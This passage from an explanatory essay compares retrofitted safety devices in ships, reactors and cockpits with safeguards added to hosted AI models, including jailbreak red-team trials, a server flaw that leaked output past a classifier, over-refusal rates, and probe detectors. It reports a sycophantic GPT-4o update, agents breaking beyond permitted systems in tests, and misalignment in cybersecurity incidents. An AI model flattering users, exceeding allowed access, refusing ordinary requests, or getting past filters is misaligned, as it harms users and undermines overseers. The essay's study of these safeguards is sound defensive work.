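Much therefore depends on what counts as a significant change. The Act's introductory text equates it with a "substantial modification", a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before sale. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose. This definition is hard to apply to older systems, because a system sold before the duties began may never have had such an assessment, and so has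 no list of planned changes. Turning a tool that sorts job applications into one that recommends dismissals would clearly be a significant change, but replacing its language model with a newer one is harder to classify.

The rules for general-purpose models are more lenient about changes but stricter about deadlines. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission said that providers don't have to retrain older models, or make them unlearn material, when they can't apply the Act's copyright and data requirements to training they have already done. Providers also don't have to reconstruct information about training data if it is missing or disproportionately hard to recover. They must disclose and justify these gaps. The guidelines also treat later training by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a developer could presumably give a model from early 2025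 another round of post-training in 2026 and still have until August 2027 to comply.

This division seems sensible. A developer cannot go back and keep records it failed to keep in 2023, and retraining a large model to fix a gap in the paperwork would be very expensive. But the developer of one of the most capable models can still assess its dangers, report serious incidents and protect its weights from theft, since these duties don't depend on the past.

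The case for exempting old systems is strongest when they will soon be replaced. Developers often replace their hosted models within a year or two, so a short exemption may do little harm, as in the three-year version of the waiting calculation. Exemptions also protect buyers who relied on the old rules, and they free the limited number of qualified assessors to examine new systems. But a hospital or employer may keep a specialised system running long after its developer has moved on to newer models. For such a system, an exemption without an end date resembles the open-ended wait for a new missile.

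An exemption can also keep the systems it covers in use for longer. The economist Howard Gruenspecht argued in *Differentiated Regulation* (1982) that stricter emission standards for new cars made those cars more expensive, so people kept older, dirtier ones for longer. The AI Act could have a similar effect by making a new hiring system more expensive than an exempt one. It may also discourage improvements to old systems, including their safety features, because a provider that isn't sure what counts as a significant change has a reason to make none. Companies also have an incentive to get products onto the market just before the duties begin.

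A temporary exemption avoids the worst of these problems because its fixed end date forces the owner to plan to comply or withdraw the system. The owner can no longer keep using the system unchanged because a replacement is late. Fowler proposed finishing the work on aircraft weapons by 1985, but no one with the power to enforce that date adopted it. The 2030 deadline for systems used by public authorities is better because it is a legal obligation, although the EU showed in 2026 that it is willing to move its deadlines.

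## Safety devices that caused accidents

A deadline for fitting a safety device helps only if the device makes the system safer. Adding a device changes the system, and that change can itself cause accidents. The basic test is whether the device removes more risk than it adds.

Suppose an old machine has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a serious accident, and a device would prevent nine out of ten such accidents, removing a risk of 9 in 100,000 a year. If the device also has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing an equally serious accident, it makes the machine slightly more dangerous. A device that guards against a very rare accident has to be extremely reliable, because it could go wrong on any ordinary day. This comparison leaves out money and lost usefulness, such as the legitimate requests that an AI filter wrongly refuses, so a device can reduce the risk of accidents and still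 not be worth having.

An added safety device can cause an accident by using up a margin that the old design needed, by breaking and damaging the system around it, or by working as intended in a situation nobody planned for.

### Lifeboats on an unstable ship

The Titanic sank in April 1912 with too few lifeboats. That month the American steamboat inspectors began to base the lifeboat space they required on a ship's number of passengers instead of its tonnage. The Eastland, an excursion steamer on the Great Lakes, had to cut its limit from 2,200 passengers to 2,000 for the 1913 season because it didn't have boats and rafts for more. Congress then took up the Seamen's Act, which required passenger ships to carry additional boats and rafts.

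The designers of the passenger ship Eastland planned for six lifeboats. By July 1915 it carried 11, plus 37 rafts weighing about 1,100 pounds each, according to *the ss eastland disaster chicago* (2016), a post on a Chicago history blog. Most of this equipment was on the upper decks. On July 24 about 2,500 people boarded for a company picnic, and the ship rolled over while still tied to the dock in Chicago, killing 844.

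When a ship tilts, the water pushes up harder on the low side and turns it upright again. Weight added high up weakens this effect. Suppose a 2,000-ton ship takes on 20 tons of rafts, 30 feet above its centre of gravity. The centre of gravity rises by 20 × 30 ÷ 2,020 feet, or about three and a half inches. That hardly matters if it could rise three feet before the ship became unstable, but if it could rise only six inches, the rafts use up more than half the margin.

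The Eastland had a long record of instability. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the ship was top-heavy, its ballast tanks were poorly designed, and successive owners had modified it to go faster and carry more people. The magazine quotes the historian George Hilton, who compared the ship to a bicycle because it was stable when moving and unstable when loading or unloading. Safety inspectors checked only how it behaved while moving, and nobody tested how the extra boats and rafts affected its stability. The ship capsized at the dock, after the passengers had boarded and the crew had taken in the gangplanks.

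gCaptain, a shipping news site, attributes the extra equipment to new international rules on safety at sea. The American rules seem a likelier explanation, since the inspectors had already limited the Eastland's passengers by its lifeboat space. Their rule also gave the owner a reason to add boats, because more boats meant more passengers. By 1915 the ship had life jackets for 2,570 passengers and crew. At 140 pounds each, 500 more passengers weigh 35 tons, compared with about 20 tons for all 37 rafts. So the larger crowd may have done more to unbalance the ship than the rafts themselves.

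Writers on the disaster disagree about how much to blame the boats. According to gCaptain, the Eastland very likely would not have capsized if the Titanic hadn't sunk. In remarks published by WTTW, a speaker from the Eastland Disaster Historical Society pointed out that the ship had safely carried passengers to the same company's picnic the year before, and that the owners had since added boats and rafts to the top deck. This suggests that the added weight mattered, but the two trips may have differed in other ways, including how the crew filled the ballast tanks. According to a review of Hilton's *Eastland* (1995), the first comprehensive history, the ship's earlier alterations were to blame along with the added boats and rafts. The evidence supports calling the boats a contributing cause, though probably no more than that, on a ship that was already close to capsizing.

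### A plate meant to control molten fuel

Fermi 1 was a nuclear reactor in Michigan cooled by liquid sodium. The sodium entered below the core, where a cone-shaped steel guide helped turn it upward through the fuel. If the fuel melted, it might fall onto this guide and collect in a mass large enough to restart the chain reaction. So the designers covered the guide with six thin plates of zirconium, a metal with a higher melting point than steel, to help any molten fuel spread out.

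Touran (2022) dates the plates to 1959, four years before the reactor first ran, which makes them a late design change rather than a retrofit. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, says only that "someone" raised the concern about molten fuel, so it isn't clear whether the plant's owners or a regulator first asked for the plates.

Two of the plates came loose. In June 1966 workers noticed that the sodium leaving some of the fuel was 20 to 25% hotter than expected, and by August the difference was 40 to 47%. They suspected faulty instruments and moved some fuel to new positions to check. On October 5, operators were raising the power when radiation alarms went off, and they shut the reactor down. Two fuel assemblies had partly melted. *Meltdown Proof* (Lochbaum, 2013) summarises calculations and laboratory experiments indicating that a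 plate had blocked about 97% of the coolant flowing to the two assemblies.

Workers took two years to find the plate that most likely blocked the coolant. In March 1968 they removed one bent plate and believed that the other five were still in place. That autumn they drained the sodium and could see a part of the guide that fuel had hidden. The plate there was missing, and they found it elsewhere under the core, bent and flattened. Costello (1969), in *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant*, a report by the reactor's developers, judged that its broad flat surface made it more likely than the first plate to have caused the blockage.

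This is the clearest case because the added part physically stopped the reactor from cooling its fuel. Lochbaum argues that the designers could have avoided the accident by asking what would happen if a plate broke loose. Even without hindsight, that was a reasonable question to ask about a thin sheet of metal screwed down in a stream of coolant. The operators also had four months of warnings and kept restarting the reactor.

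Engineers later concluded that a complete loss of coolant flow, the accident the plates were meant for, was impossible. If so, the plates removed no risk, and even a tiny chance of one coming loose meant that they increased risk overall. The designers in 1959 presumably thought the accident was possible, so their judgement was more defensible than it looks now. But they should have compared the chance of that accident with the chance of a plate coming loose.

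### A door that kept the captain out

Before September 11, 2001, a determined passenger could force open an airliner's cockpit door. The US aviation regulator was the first to require stronger doors, and international and European rules followed. The Airbus used for Germanwings flight 9525 had entered service in 1991 and later received a bulletproof cockpit door with electric locks.

On March 24, 2015, the captain of a flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit. His co-pilot, now alone, set the autopilot to descend and kept the door locked. The cockpit recorder picked up the door buzzer, calls from the cabin, knocking and finally violent blows on the door. About ten minutes after the descent began, the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

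Officials had considered the risks of a stronger cockpit door. *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), by the French accident investigation agency BEA, describes an American team of aircraft designers, airlines, pilots and flight attendants that studied the change after the 2001 attacks. The team judged the safety risks small compared with the new threat from hijackers, apparently without putting numbers on either. Regulators later dealt with specific problems, such as a sudden loss of cabin pressure or a pilot collapsing alone in the cockpit. For the second case, cabin crew had an emergency code that opened the door after a short delay unless someone inside refused, an option presumably included because a hijacker might force a flight attendant to reveal the code.

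The regulators assumed that the threat would come from the cabin, and BEA found that they had "not fully considered" one from inside the cockpit. Security Buyer quotes a stronger claim, made in 2014 by David Neeleman, the founder of the airline JetBlue: "nobody ever thought about having to protect the passengers from the pilots". BEA, however, lists earlier crashes, from the 1980s and 1990s, in which a pilot deliberately flew, or may have flown, into the ground or sea. In 1999 an EgyptAir co-pilot, alone at the controls, put his aircraft into a dive that killed 217 people. The captain got back into the cockpit but couldn't save the aircraft, so an open door might not have saved flight 9525 either.

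In another case on BEA's list, from 2012, a JetBlue captain began talking incoherently and left the cockpit. The first officer brought in an off-duty captain to help. The disturbed captain tried to get back in with his code, but passengers restrained him and the other two pilots landed safely. A door that captains could always open from outside would have made that flight more dangerous.

BEA attributed the Germanwings crash to the co-pilot's deliberate act and to a medical system that relied on pilots to report their own illnesses. It also found that the cockpit door had prevented anyone from entering in time. It considered fingerprint locks, keys and moving the door to behind the toilet, but concluded that "a door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides." It recommended no redesign because it thought a terrorist attack was the greater danger.

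The death tolls give that decision some support. Sixteen months earlier, a Mozambican airliner had crashed in Namibia, killing 33 people, after a similar descent during which someone knocked to get into the cockpit. Together the two crashes killed 183 people, about as many as a single hijacked airliner might carry. If the stronger doors have prevented even one hijacking that would have ended in a crash, they have probably saved about as many lives as were lost in these two. Whether they have is a matter of judgement, because nobody can count hijackings that never happened.

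European regulators quickly recommended that airlines keep at least two people in the cockpit at all times. This time they also checked whether the remedy created new dangers, since a flight attendant entering the cockpit might be a threat too. Their task force found no reported incidents at airlines that already followed the practice. It advised keeping the rule, training crews for it and evaluating its benefits after a year. BEA thought the rule would make a pilot's suicide harder but couldn't prevent it, because some earlier crashes had happened with two pilots at the controls.

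### Sagan's argument about extra protection

Scott Sagan, an American political scientist, argues more broadly that added protection can backfire. After 2001, experts urged the United States to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned that this might make the sites less secure. He observed that leaders have good political reasons to be seen acting after a disaster, even when they don't know what caused it. Adding guards is then the simplest and most tempting response.

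He gave three reasons why the extra guards could do harm:

- **Common-cause failure.** Each new guard may be the one who helps a thief past all the others. If every guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to do so, a force of 50 has about a 1 in 20 chance of including at least one.
- **Diffused responsibility.** People relax when they think someone else is watching. Suppose one guard catches 90% of intruders. Two equally alert guards working independently would miss only 1%. But if each relies on the other and catches only 65%, together they miss about 12%, which is worse than one guard alone.
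- **Riskier operation.** Managers who feel better protected may take more risks. The Eastland fits this pattern, since extra lifeboats allowed the owner to carry more passengers.

These figures illustrate how the mechanisms work, but not how often they occur. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulated a simple security system as managers added guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-cause failure. The simulation starts from Sagan's hypotheses, so it can show that his argument is internally consistent, but it provides little evidence about how real guards behave.

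Rollover bars on tractors are a good counterexample. If they cut overturn deaths by the estimated 71%, they prevent about 3.2 deaths a year for every 100,000 tractors fitted. They add a little weight high on the tractor, as the lifeboats did on the Eastland, and drivers who trust them may take steeper slopes. But if 71% fewer people die for the same number of overturns, overturns would have to more than triple before the bars failed the net-risk test. The 71% is an estimate rather than the result of a controlled trial, but the bars would still be worth fitting if the true figure were a good deal lower.

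Sagan's argument seems strongest when the added protection consists of people or changes how people behave. It seems weaker for a tractor's rollover bar, which doesn't depend on people who might rely on one another and acts only when the tractor tips over. His argument is a good reason to check for these effects before adding a protection, but not to assume that they will outweigh the benefit.

### Checking the whole system again

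A careful engineer analyses the whole system again with the new device installed, including in conditions where the device isn't needed. The Eastland needed its lifeboats only in an emergency on the lake, but it had to carry their weight at the dock too. Naval architects can measure a ship's stability by moving a known weight across the deck and recording how far the ship tilts. This test would have cost little compared with the ship. They have to test the particular ship, because lifeboats that are harmless on most ships can be dangerous on one with almost no margin of stability.

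The engineer also tests the device together with the parts around it. After the Fermi accident, engineers used a test loop that reproduced the reactor's flow to study how a plate could block the coolant. Running a plate in such a loop beforehand, long enough to see whether its screws held, might have exposed the weakness. Touran's other lessons from the accident are to design inlets that are hard to block, keep the core free of parts that can break off, and install instruments that detect a blockage early.

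Testing is less effective at predicting human behaviour. Engineers can fire bullets at a cockpit door, but they can't run a trial that shows how often a pilot will misuse it. They can study past cases and the door's record in service. A simple malfunction can also lock out the wrong person, as happened to a Delta captain in early 2015. His co-pilot landed the aircraft safely, according to BuzzFeed News' *Safety Of Auto-Locking Cockpit Door Questioned After Germanwings Crash* (2015).

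Some problems with a safety device will appear only in service, so the owner needs a way to remove it. Removal shouldn't be so easy that operators take out a useful device because it slows them down, but the people responsible for the system should be able to do it without rebuilding everything. At Fermi 1, the designers had attached the plates with ordinary screws, in a spot that nobody could reach once the reactor had run. To remove the four that were still attached, workers practised on a full mock-up and drained the sodium from the reactor vessel. They melted the heads of the screws with a tool lowered through a six-inch opening, pried the plates loose and prepared to cut into a coolant pipe to pull them out, but the plates were still inside more than two years after the accident.

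## Safeguards added to an AI model its developer still runs

Removing a faulty safeguard from a hosted AI model is much easier than removing the plates from the Fermi 1 reactor. The developer can often do it within a day, because every user has to go through its servers and a single change there can reach all of them at once. No tractor maker or weapons laboratory had this advantage. After installing a safeguard, the developer still has to find out whether it works and what else it has changed, which is harder.

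O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, set out the options early. They were writing for developers who discover after release that a model is more dangerous than they thought. Testing may have missed something, or users may have found ways to make the model more capable, for example by connecting it to other software. The authors sorted the possible responses into five groups:

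- restrictions on particular users, such as blocking an account or admitting only approved customers;
- limits on how often people can use the model;
- restrictions on capabilities or features, including filters on answers and further training;
- restrictions on certain uses, such as high-stakes applications;
- shutdown, from taking the model off the market to destroying it.

They also described four stages: preparing, monitoring, carrying out the correction, and restoring service. All of this assumes that the developer controls access. They acknowledged that most of the restrictions can't be enforced on open-weight models.

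O'Brien and colleagues expected something like Collingridge's dilemma even for hosted models. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before many other products depended on either. Withdrawing a model that runs inside thousands of products would be much harder. The researchers therefore advised developers to reserve the right to restrict a model in their contracts, and to arrange fallbacks for customers who can't safely lose the service.

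Developers have since added detectors, not included in the 2023 list, that read a model's internal activity. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, reports that its members rely more on safeguards around a finished model than on experimental methods for removing dangerous knowledge from it, because they can install and assess the safeguards more reliably.

### Limits on users and functions

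The simplest safeguards leave the model unchanged and restrict who can use it, how much, or for what. These restrictions are procedural, but the server enforces them, so nobody has to remember to follow them.

In a hypothetical example from O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises the hourly limit on each customer's requests, and customers discover that they can now run the model as an agent, a program that works through a long task by itself. Some use these agents for a political destabilisation campaign. The company restores the old limit for everyone except a few approved customers with safety-critical work. It then has to check that the exempt customers' systems still work and that none of those customers is running the campaign. It doesn't have to test for new model behaviour, because the model hasn't changed.

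X, the social network, added safeguards to its AI model Grok in January 2026, after users had made it produce sexualised images of real people. X said that only paying subscribers could now create or edit images through the Grok account. It also said it had stopped the account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and that it would block such images in places where they were illegal.

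The subscriber limit reduces the number of people who can misuse the tool and makes them easier to identify, but a paying customer could do as much harm as before. The ban on certain edits addresses the harm directly but is harder to test, because X has to check many ways of asking for the same picture, along with ordinary edits that the ban shouldn't affect. To cover a hosted model fully, the developer also has to find every route to it. Grok had its own app and website, so a successful test of the Grok account on X wouldn't show that the edit was impossible everywhere.

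### Classifiers on requests and answers

A classifier can stop a particular exchange without restricting the user or the whole function. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented ones, which Anthropic designed to keep people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The company had already trained its models to refuse such requests, but some users get past this training with ways of asking known as jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues were most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which work on the great majority of questions in a subject. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a person without expertise can't tell a good answer from a bad one, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally is much less useful. Someone with a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each of ten steps would have about a 0.6% chance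 of getting all ten. This assumes that the steps are independent, which is as doubtful here as it was for strong links. The team offered its own version of the calculation only as an illustration.

The team began with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language on what is allowed. The rules permit explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then wrote thousands of sample requests and answers for each category. The team expanded this set by translating and rephrasing the samples and adding known styles of jailbreak, then trained smaller or similar-sized language models on it as classifiers. To cover a new danger, the developer adds a rule and generates new examples, without changing the main model.

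One classifier checks the request. Another checks the answer as the model produces it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the server stops the answer. It can't take back words the user has already seen, so what matters in practice is the highest score so far, not the latest one. Training on the highest score alone proved unstable, because only one token in each answer then contributes to the learning. The team therefore blended the two scores:

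blended score = (1 − ω) × current score + ω × highest score so far

The weight ω started at zero and rose to one by three-quarters of the way through training.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, but none of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have offered it to customers.

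Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, trained on rules about chemical weapons only. The main model blocked 14% of a large set of automatically generated jailbreaks on its own and more than 95% with the classifiers. The classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations and increased the computation needed to produce an answer by 23.7%.

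These results come from different systems, though people often quote them together. The classifiers that withstood months of human effort refused 44% of traffic, while those with the 0.38% refusal rate faced only automated attacks. That rate is also low partly because the classifiers covered a narrow subject. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's wider set of rules, refusals came to about 1.74%. The 0.38% figure is a rough estimate because it represents only 19 of 5,000 conversations.

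The human trial also exposed a fault outside the classifiers. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the team found that the server had kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier correctly flagged the answer. A sound rollover bar can fail in a similar way if a farmer attaches it with the wrong bolts. A developer therefore has to test the installed system, including the software that acts on the classifier's score. Anthropic later reported that a bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak against the first generation of classifiers, presumably in a later trial than the one Sharma and colleagues describe.

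### Ten million requests

Even a refusal rate of a fraction of one percent matters, because harmful requests are rarer still. For example, a service might receive 10 million requests, 100 of them harmful, and use a filter that catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones.

- It stops 95 harmful requests and misses 5.
- It also blocks about 10,000 harmless requests, because 0.1% of 9,999,900 is 9,999.9.

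Fewer than 1% of the blocked requests are harmful. Raising the catch rate to 99% would stop four more harmful requests but would not reduce the 10,000 false alarms. For half the blocked requests to be harmful, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

If one of the five requests the filter misses could help to kill thousands of people, stopping the other 95 may still justify irritating 10,000 customers. But so many false alarms limit what the developer can reasonably do to people whose requests are flagged. A refusal that invites the user to rephrase does little harm, but closing the account on the first flag would punish about 105 innocent people for every guilty one. Having a person review each flag for two minutes would take more than 330 hours, and reviewers would see so few real cases that they would probably start to miss them.

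The example treats each harmful request as a separate event, but a determined person will try again. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, 14 attempts would give slightly better than even odds of at least one success. This is a good reason to combine a filter with limits on accounts. Several flags on one account are stronger evidence than one, but they aren't conclusive, because a chemist may trip the filter repeatedly for the same innocent reason. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms were more noticeable on questions about chemistry, so the average false alarm rate understates the burden on chemists, who may also be among those who would benefit most from the model.

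### Detectors that read the model's internal activity

The developer can reduce both the compute required and the false alarms by using a lightweight detector to decide which exchanges to examine more closely. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's second generation of classifiers, which use this design.

The team first had to fix a weakness in the original design, which checked requests and answers separately. An answer in coded language can look innocent to a classifier that hasn't seen the request that set up the code. The team replaced the separate checks with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request. In trials, human attackers found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt as with the separate checks, but the exchange classifier needed about 50% more computing.

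The cheap detector is a linear probe. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the server normally discards after use. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

probability of harm = σ(W · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *W* and *b* are learned in training, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between zero and one. The probe adds very little computation because the main model has already computed the activations. For a probe on a mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues calculated about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

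A simple probe raises too many false alarms, because a single odd word can push its score up. The team averaged the scores over 16 tokens in training, so that only sustained signs of harm counted. Standard training would also push the probe to treat an ordinary opening paragraph as suspicious if the conversation later became harmful. The team therefore changed how training penalised mistakes, giving most weight to the places where the probe was most confident of harm, so the probe could give the ordinary opening a low score without penalty.

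In the finished system, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger exchange classifier. The server then combines the two scores for those exchanges, giving 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier. In the example above, the larger classifier would check 550,000 requests instead of 10 million. A false alarm from the probe uses some computing but doesn't by itself block the user.

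Anthropic estimates that the whole system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run its Claude Opus 4 model, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. In a month-long shadow deployment on another model, the system scored real requests without acting on them and flagged 0.05%. At that rate, it would flag 5,000 of 10 million requests. If only 100 of the 10 million were harmful, at least 98% of the flags would be mistakes.

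Anthropic describes 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues also measured a newer version of the first-generation design, which flagged 0.073% of traffic, so the new design itself may have reduced flagging by closer to a third. An intermediate version without the probe flagged even less, 0.036%, but the probe's clearest benefit is lower cost.

The evidence on attacks is encouraging but limited. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, people found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. The first-generation design had shown 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to find between three and four, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The trials also differed in their questions, payments and guarded models. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks in the version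 without the probe, with substantial effort, which suggests that a bounty programme alone can miss them.

Cunningham and colleagues also checked whether the probe and the classifier make the same mistakes. The two detectors' scores on attempted jailbreaks agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers, so combining the probe with a classifier helped more. ENDS has two different strong links for the same reason. But the detectors are only partly independent, because the team trained both on examples from the same set of rules and, in its experiments, trained the probe on another classifier's scores. If the rules leave out a danger, both detectors are likely to miss it.

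A probe is also tied to one version of the main model, because its weights are fitted to that version's activations, which further training changes. A separate classifier reads ordinary text, so it can often keep working when the developer replaces the main model. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers generally have to retrain probes for each new version, though this can be quick. They presumably also have to reset the thresholds and repeat at least some of the test attacks. Otherwise, an update meant to make the model friendlier could weaken a weapons filter that the developer hadn't changed.

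### A learned prefix

Filters and probes can block bad answers, but to make the model give better ones, the developer has to change either its weights or what goes into it along with the user's words. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) tried changing the input in *Patching LLMs Like Software*. They wanted a small fix that a company could issue between major versions, as software companies issue patches.

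A language model converts each token of its input into a list of numbers before processing it. The patch consists of 50 extra lists that don't correspond to any real words, placed in front of the user's text. The team trained these lists while keeping all the model's weights fixed. In Llama-2-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, each list has 4,096 numbers, so the patch contains 204,800 numbers, or about 0.003% of the model's size.

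Training the patch requires a safer reference model and has two stages. In the first, the team adjusts the patch until the patched model tends to reproduce the safer model's answers. In the second, the team compares the safer model's and the original model's answers to the same request, and adjusts the patch to make the safer answer more likely and the original one less likely. The researchers kept only pairs in which the difference was clear and the preferred answer was acceptable in itself, because otherwise training might make a harmful answer more likely just because the other was worse. Used alone, the first stage improved safety only a little, and the second made the writing worse.

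On Llama-2-7B, the patch reduced a measure of toxic language by 69%, much more than a written instruction to be safe did. LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of additional weights inside the model, reduced it by 73% but added about 200 times as many parameters as the patch. LoRA also slowed the model by 24%, compared with 2.5% for the patch, though a developer that runs its own model can usually avoid most of that slowdown by merging LoRA's additions into the existing weights. The patch's small size is more useful to a company that has to send fixes to customers than to one that hosts the model itself.

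Combining patches was much less successful. Arif and colleagues trained one patch against toxic language and another against gender bias, then tried several ways of using both on Llama-2-7B:

| Patches in use | Toxic rate | Gender bias score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.66 |
| Toxicity patch only | 43% | 0.70 |
| Average of the two patches | 100% | 0.60 |
| Second patch trained on top of the first | 83% | 0.15 |
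| One patch trained on toxicity, then on bias | 58% | 0.03 |

The toxicity rates are high because the researchers chose prompts likely to provoke toxic text. Averaging the patches completely undid the first repair. Even the best combination lost about a quarter of the improvement in toxicity, although the researchers had mixed examples of the old problem into the new training. Their conclusion that simply joining patches produces a multi-purpose patch is hard to reconcile with the 83% in the fourth row.

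Each of these prefixes affects the whole model, so a developer who adds a fifth has to test again for the four problems already fixed. Software patches can also interfere with each other, but a programmer can often see which parts of a program a patch touches. The prefix also enters the model in the same stream as the user's text, with no firm boundary between instructions and data. In the team's tests, patched models resisted known jailbreak methods about as well as the safer reference model did, but all the models were small, and the team leaves open how well patched models would resist stronger attacks.

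### Automated repair of the weights

Retraining changes the model's behaviour most thoroughly, but it has usually required researchers to propose a method, run the training, check the results and start again. In *A3* (March 2026), Zhang, Sleight and Benton introduced an AI agent that does much of this with little human help, and reported fewer failures such as flattery and political bias. In a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents work on ten known faults, including deception, jailbreaks, invented facts and leaks of private information.

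For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, wrote down a proposed method and trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the result on three to five tests of the fault. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

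The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would therefore score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%. This discouraged the agents from finding a trick that worked on only one test. When the researchers let agents optimise for a single test, the repairs didn't carry over to other tests.

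The best methods improved the models on all ten faults. The repaired models also did better than the unrepaired ones on another test the agents had never seen, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for human researchers' ideas.

The comparison with humans is weaker than it looks. Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced researchers to propose methods, but didn't let them see the results and try again. The agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts, so some of their margin was luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest, and suggest that humans should choose the tests and refine the methods that agents find. An agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so a developer could accept many failed attempts by agents.

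The study has more important limits as evidence about retrofits. Most of the target models had only about 2 to 7 billion weights, and none was serving customers whose products depended on its existing behaviour. When run for a week on two larger models, one with 72 billion weights, the agents did reduce all ten faults together, but they were optimising their scores on the same kind of automated audit that the main study had kept as an independent check.

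The researchers checked whether the repairs damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. They rejected a method only when the loss was statistically clear, so a method that caused a small loss could be accepted. None of these tests measures how often a repaired model refuses harmless requests from real users. Each repair also addressed a fault that somebody had already identified and learned to measure. The study did not compare these late repairs with safety training built into pretraining.

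### Returning to an earlier version

When a change goes wrong, the developer of a hosted model can restore the previous version. This is a repair rather than a retrofit because it adds no new protection.

OpenAI corrected GPT-4o while it was the default model in ChatGPT. On April 25, 2025, it released an update that made the model flatter users and sometimes encourage their anger or impulsive decisions. OpenAI says it first changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap, then began restoring the previous version on April 28. The rollback took about a day.

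The update combined several changes that had each looked helpful on their own. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thought might have weakened another training signal that had kept flattery in check. The update did well in OpenAI's usual tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, so it had no score to weigh against the good results.

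The previous version needed little new testing because millions of people had been using it only days before. The next update needed more, and OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and treat such problems as a reason to stop a launch. Reverting to an earlier version works only if that version was free of the fault, which is why O'Brien and colleagues allowed for withdrawing several versions at once. It also removes any real improvements that came with the bad update.

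In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused a model that works for long periods as an agent, then brought it back with added monitoring. Testing such a monitor is harder than testing a filter on single answers, because a long task may consist of hundreds of steps that each look harmless. The developer has to run whole tasks and check whether the monitor detects trouble early enough for someone to stop the agent before it sends data or deletes files.

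Pre-release tests can also miss serious faults in agents. After cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests aimed at the same behaviour. In one, the model must break into a practice system to find a hidden item, but the task is set up wrongly, so no permitted method can succeed. The test shows whether the model stops or goes beyond the system it is allowed to attack.

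## AI safety training early and late compared

Chen and colleagues repaired small models with half an hour of training, but they didn't compare those repairs with safety built in from the start. Other teams have made that comparison by training models from scratch, introducing a safety measure at different points, and testing how well it holds up.

The durability of a safeguard is how much further training or modification it survives. Researchers measure it by fine-tuning a finished model (training it further on a smaller, specialised set of text) and checking at intervals whether the unwanted knowledge or behaviour has come back. Some tests use the material the safeguard was meant to keep out. Others use harmless material, such as maths problems, to see whether the safeguard weakens when nobody is trying to remove it.

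Nearly all of these experiments compare earlier and later stages of building a model, so they provide only indirect evidence about safeguards that developers add after release. The models trained for these experiments are also small or medium-sized, with at most 6.9 billion weights.

### A capability that stays in place

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, who proposed that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" around what a model can already do. On this view, late safety training changes when the model uses a capability but leaves the capability in place, which could explain why its effects might not last. Similarly, the switches that Sandia added to arming circuits left the weapon itself complete. Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining is more like the older practice of keeping a bomb's fissile capsule in a separate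 container.

If the explanation is right, bringing back a suppressed capability should take much less data than teaching it to a model that never had it, a difference that durability tests measure.

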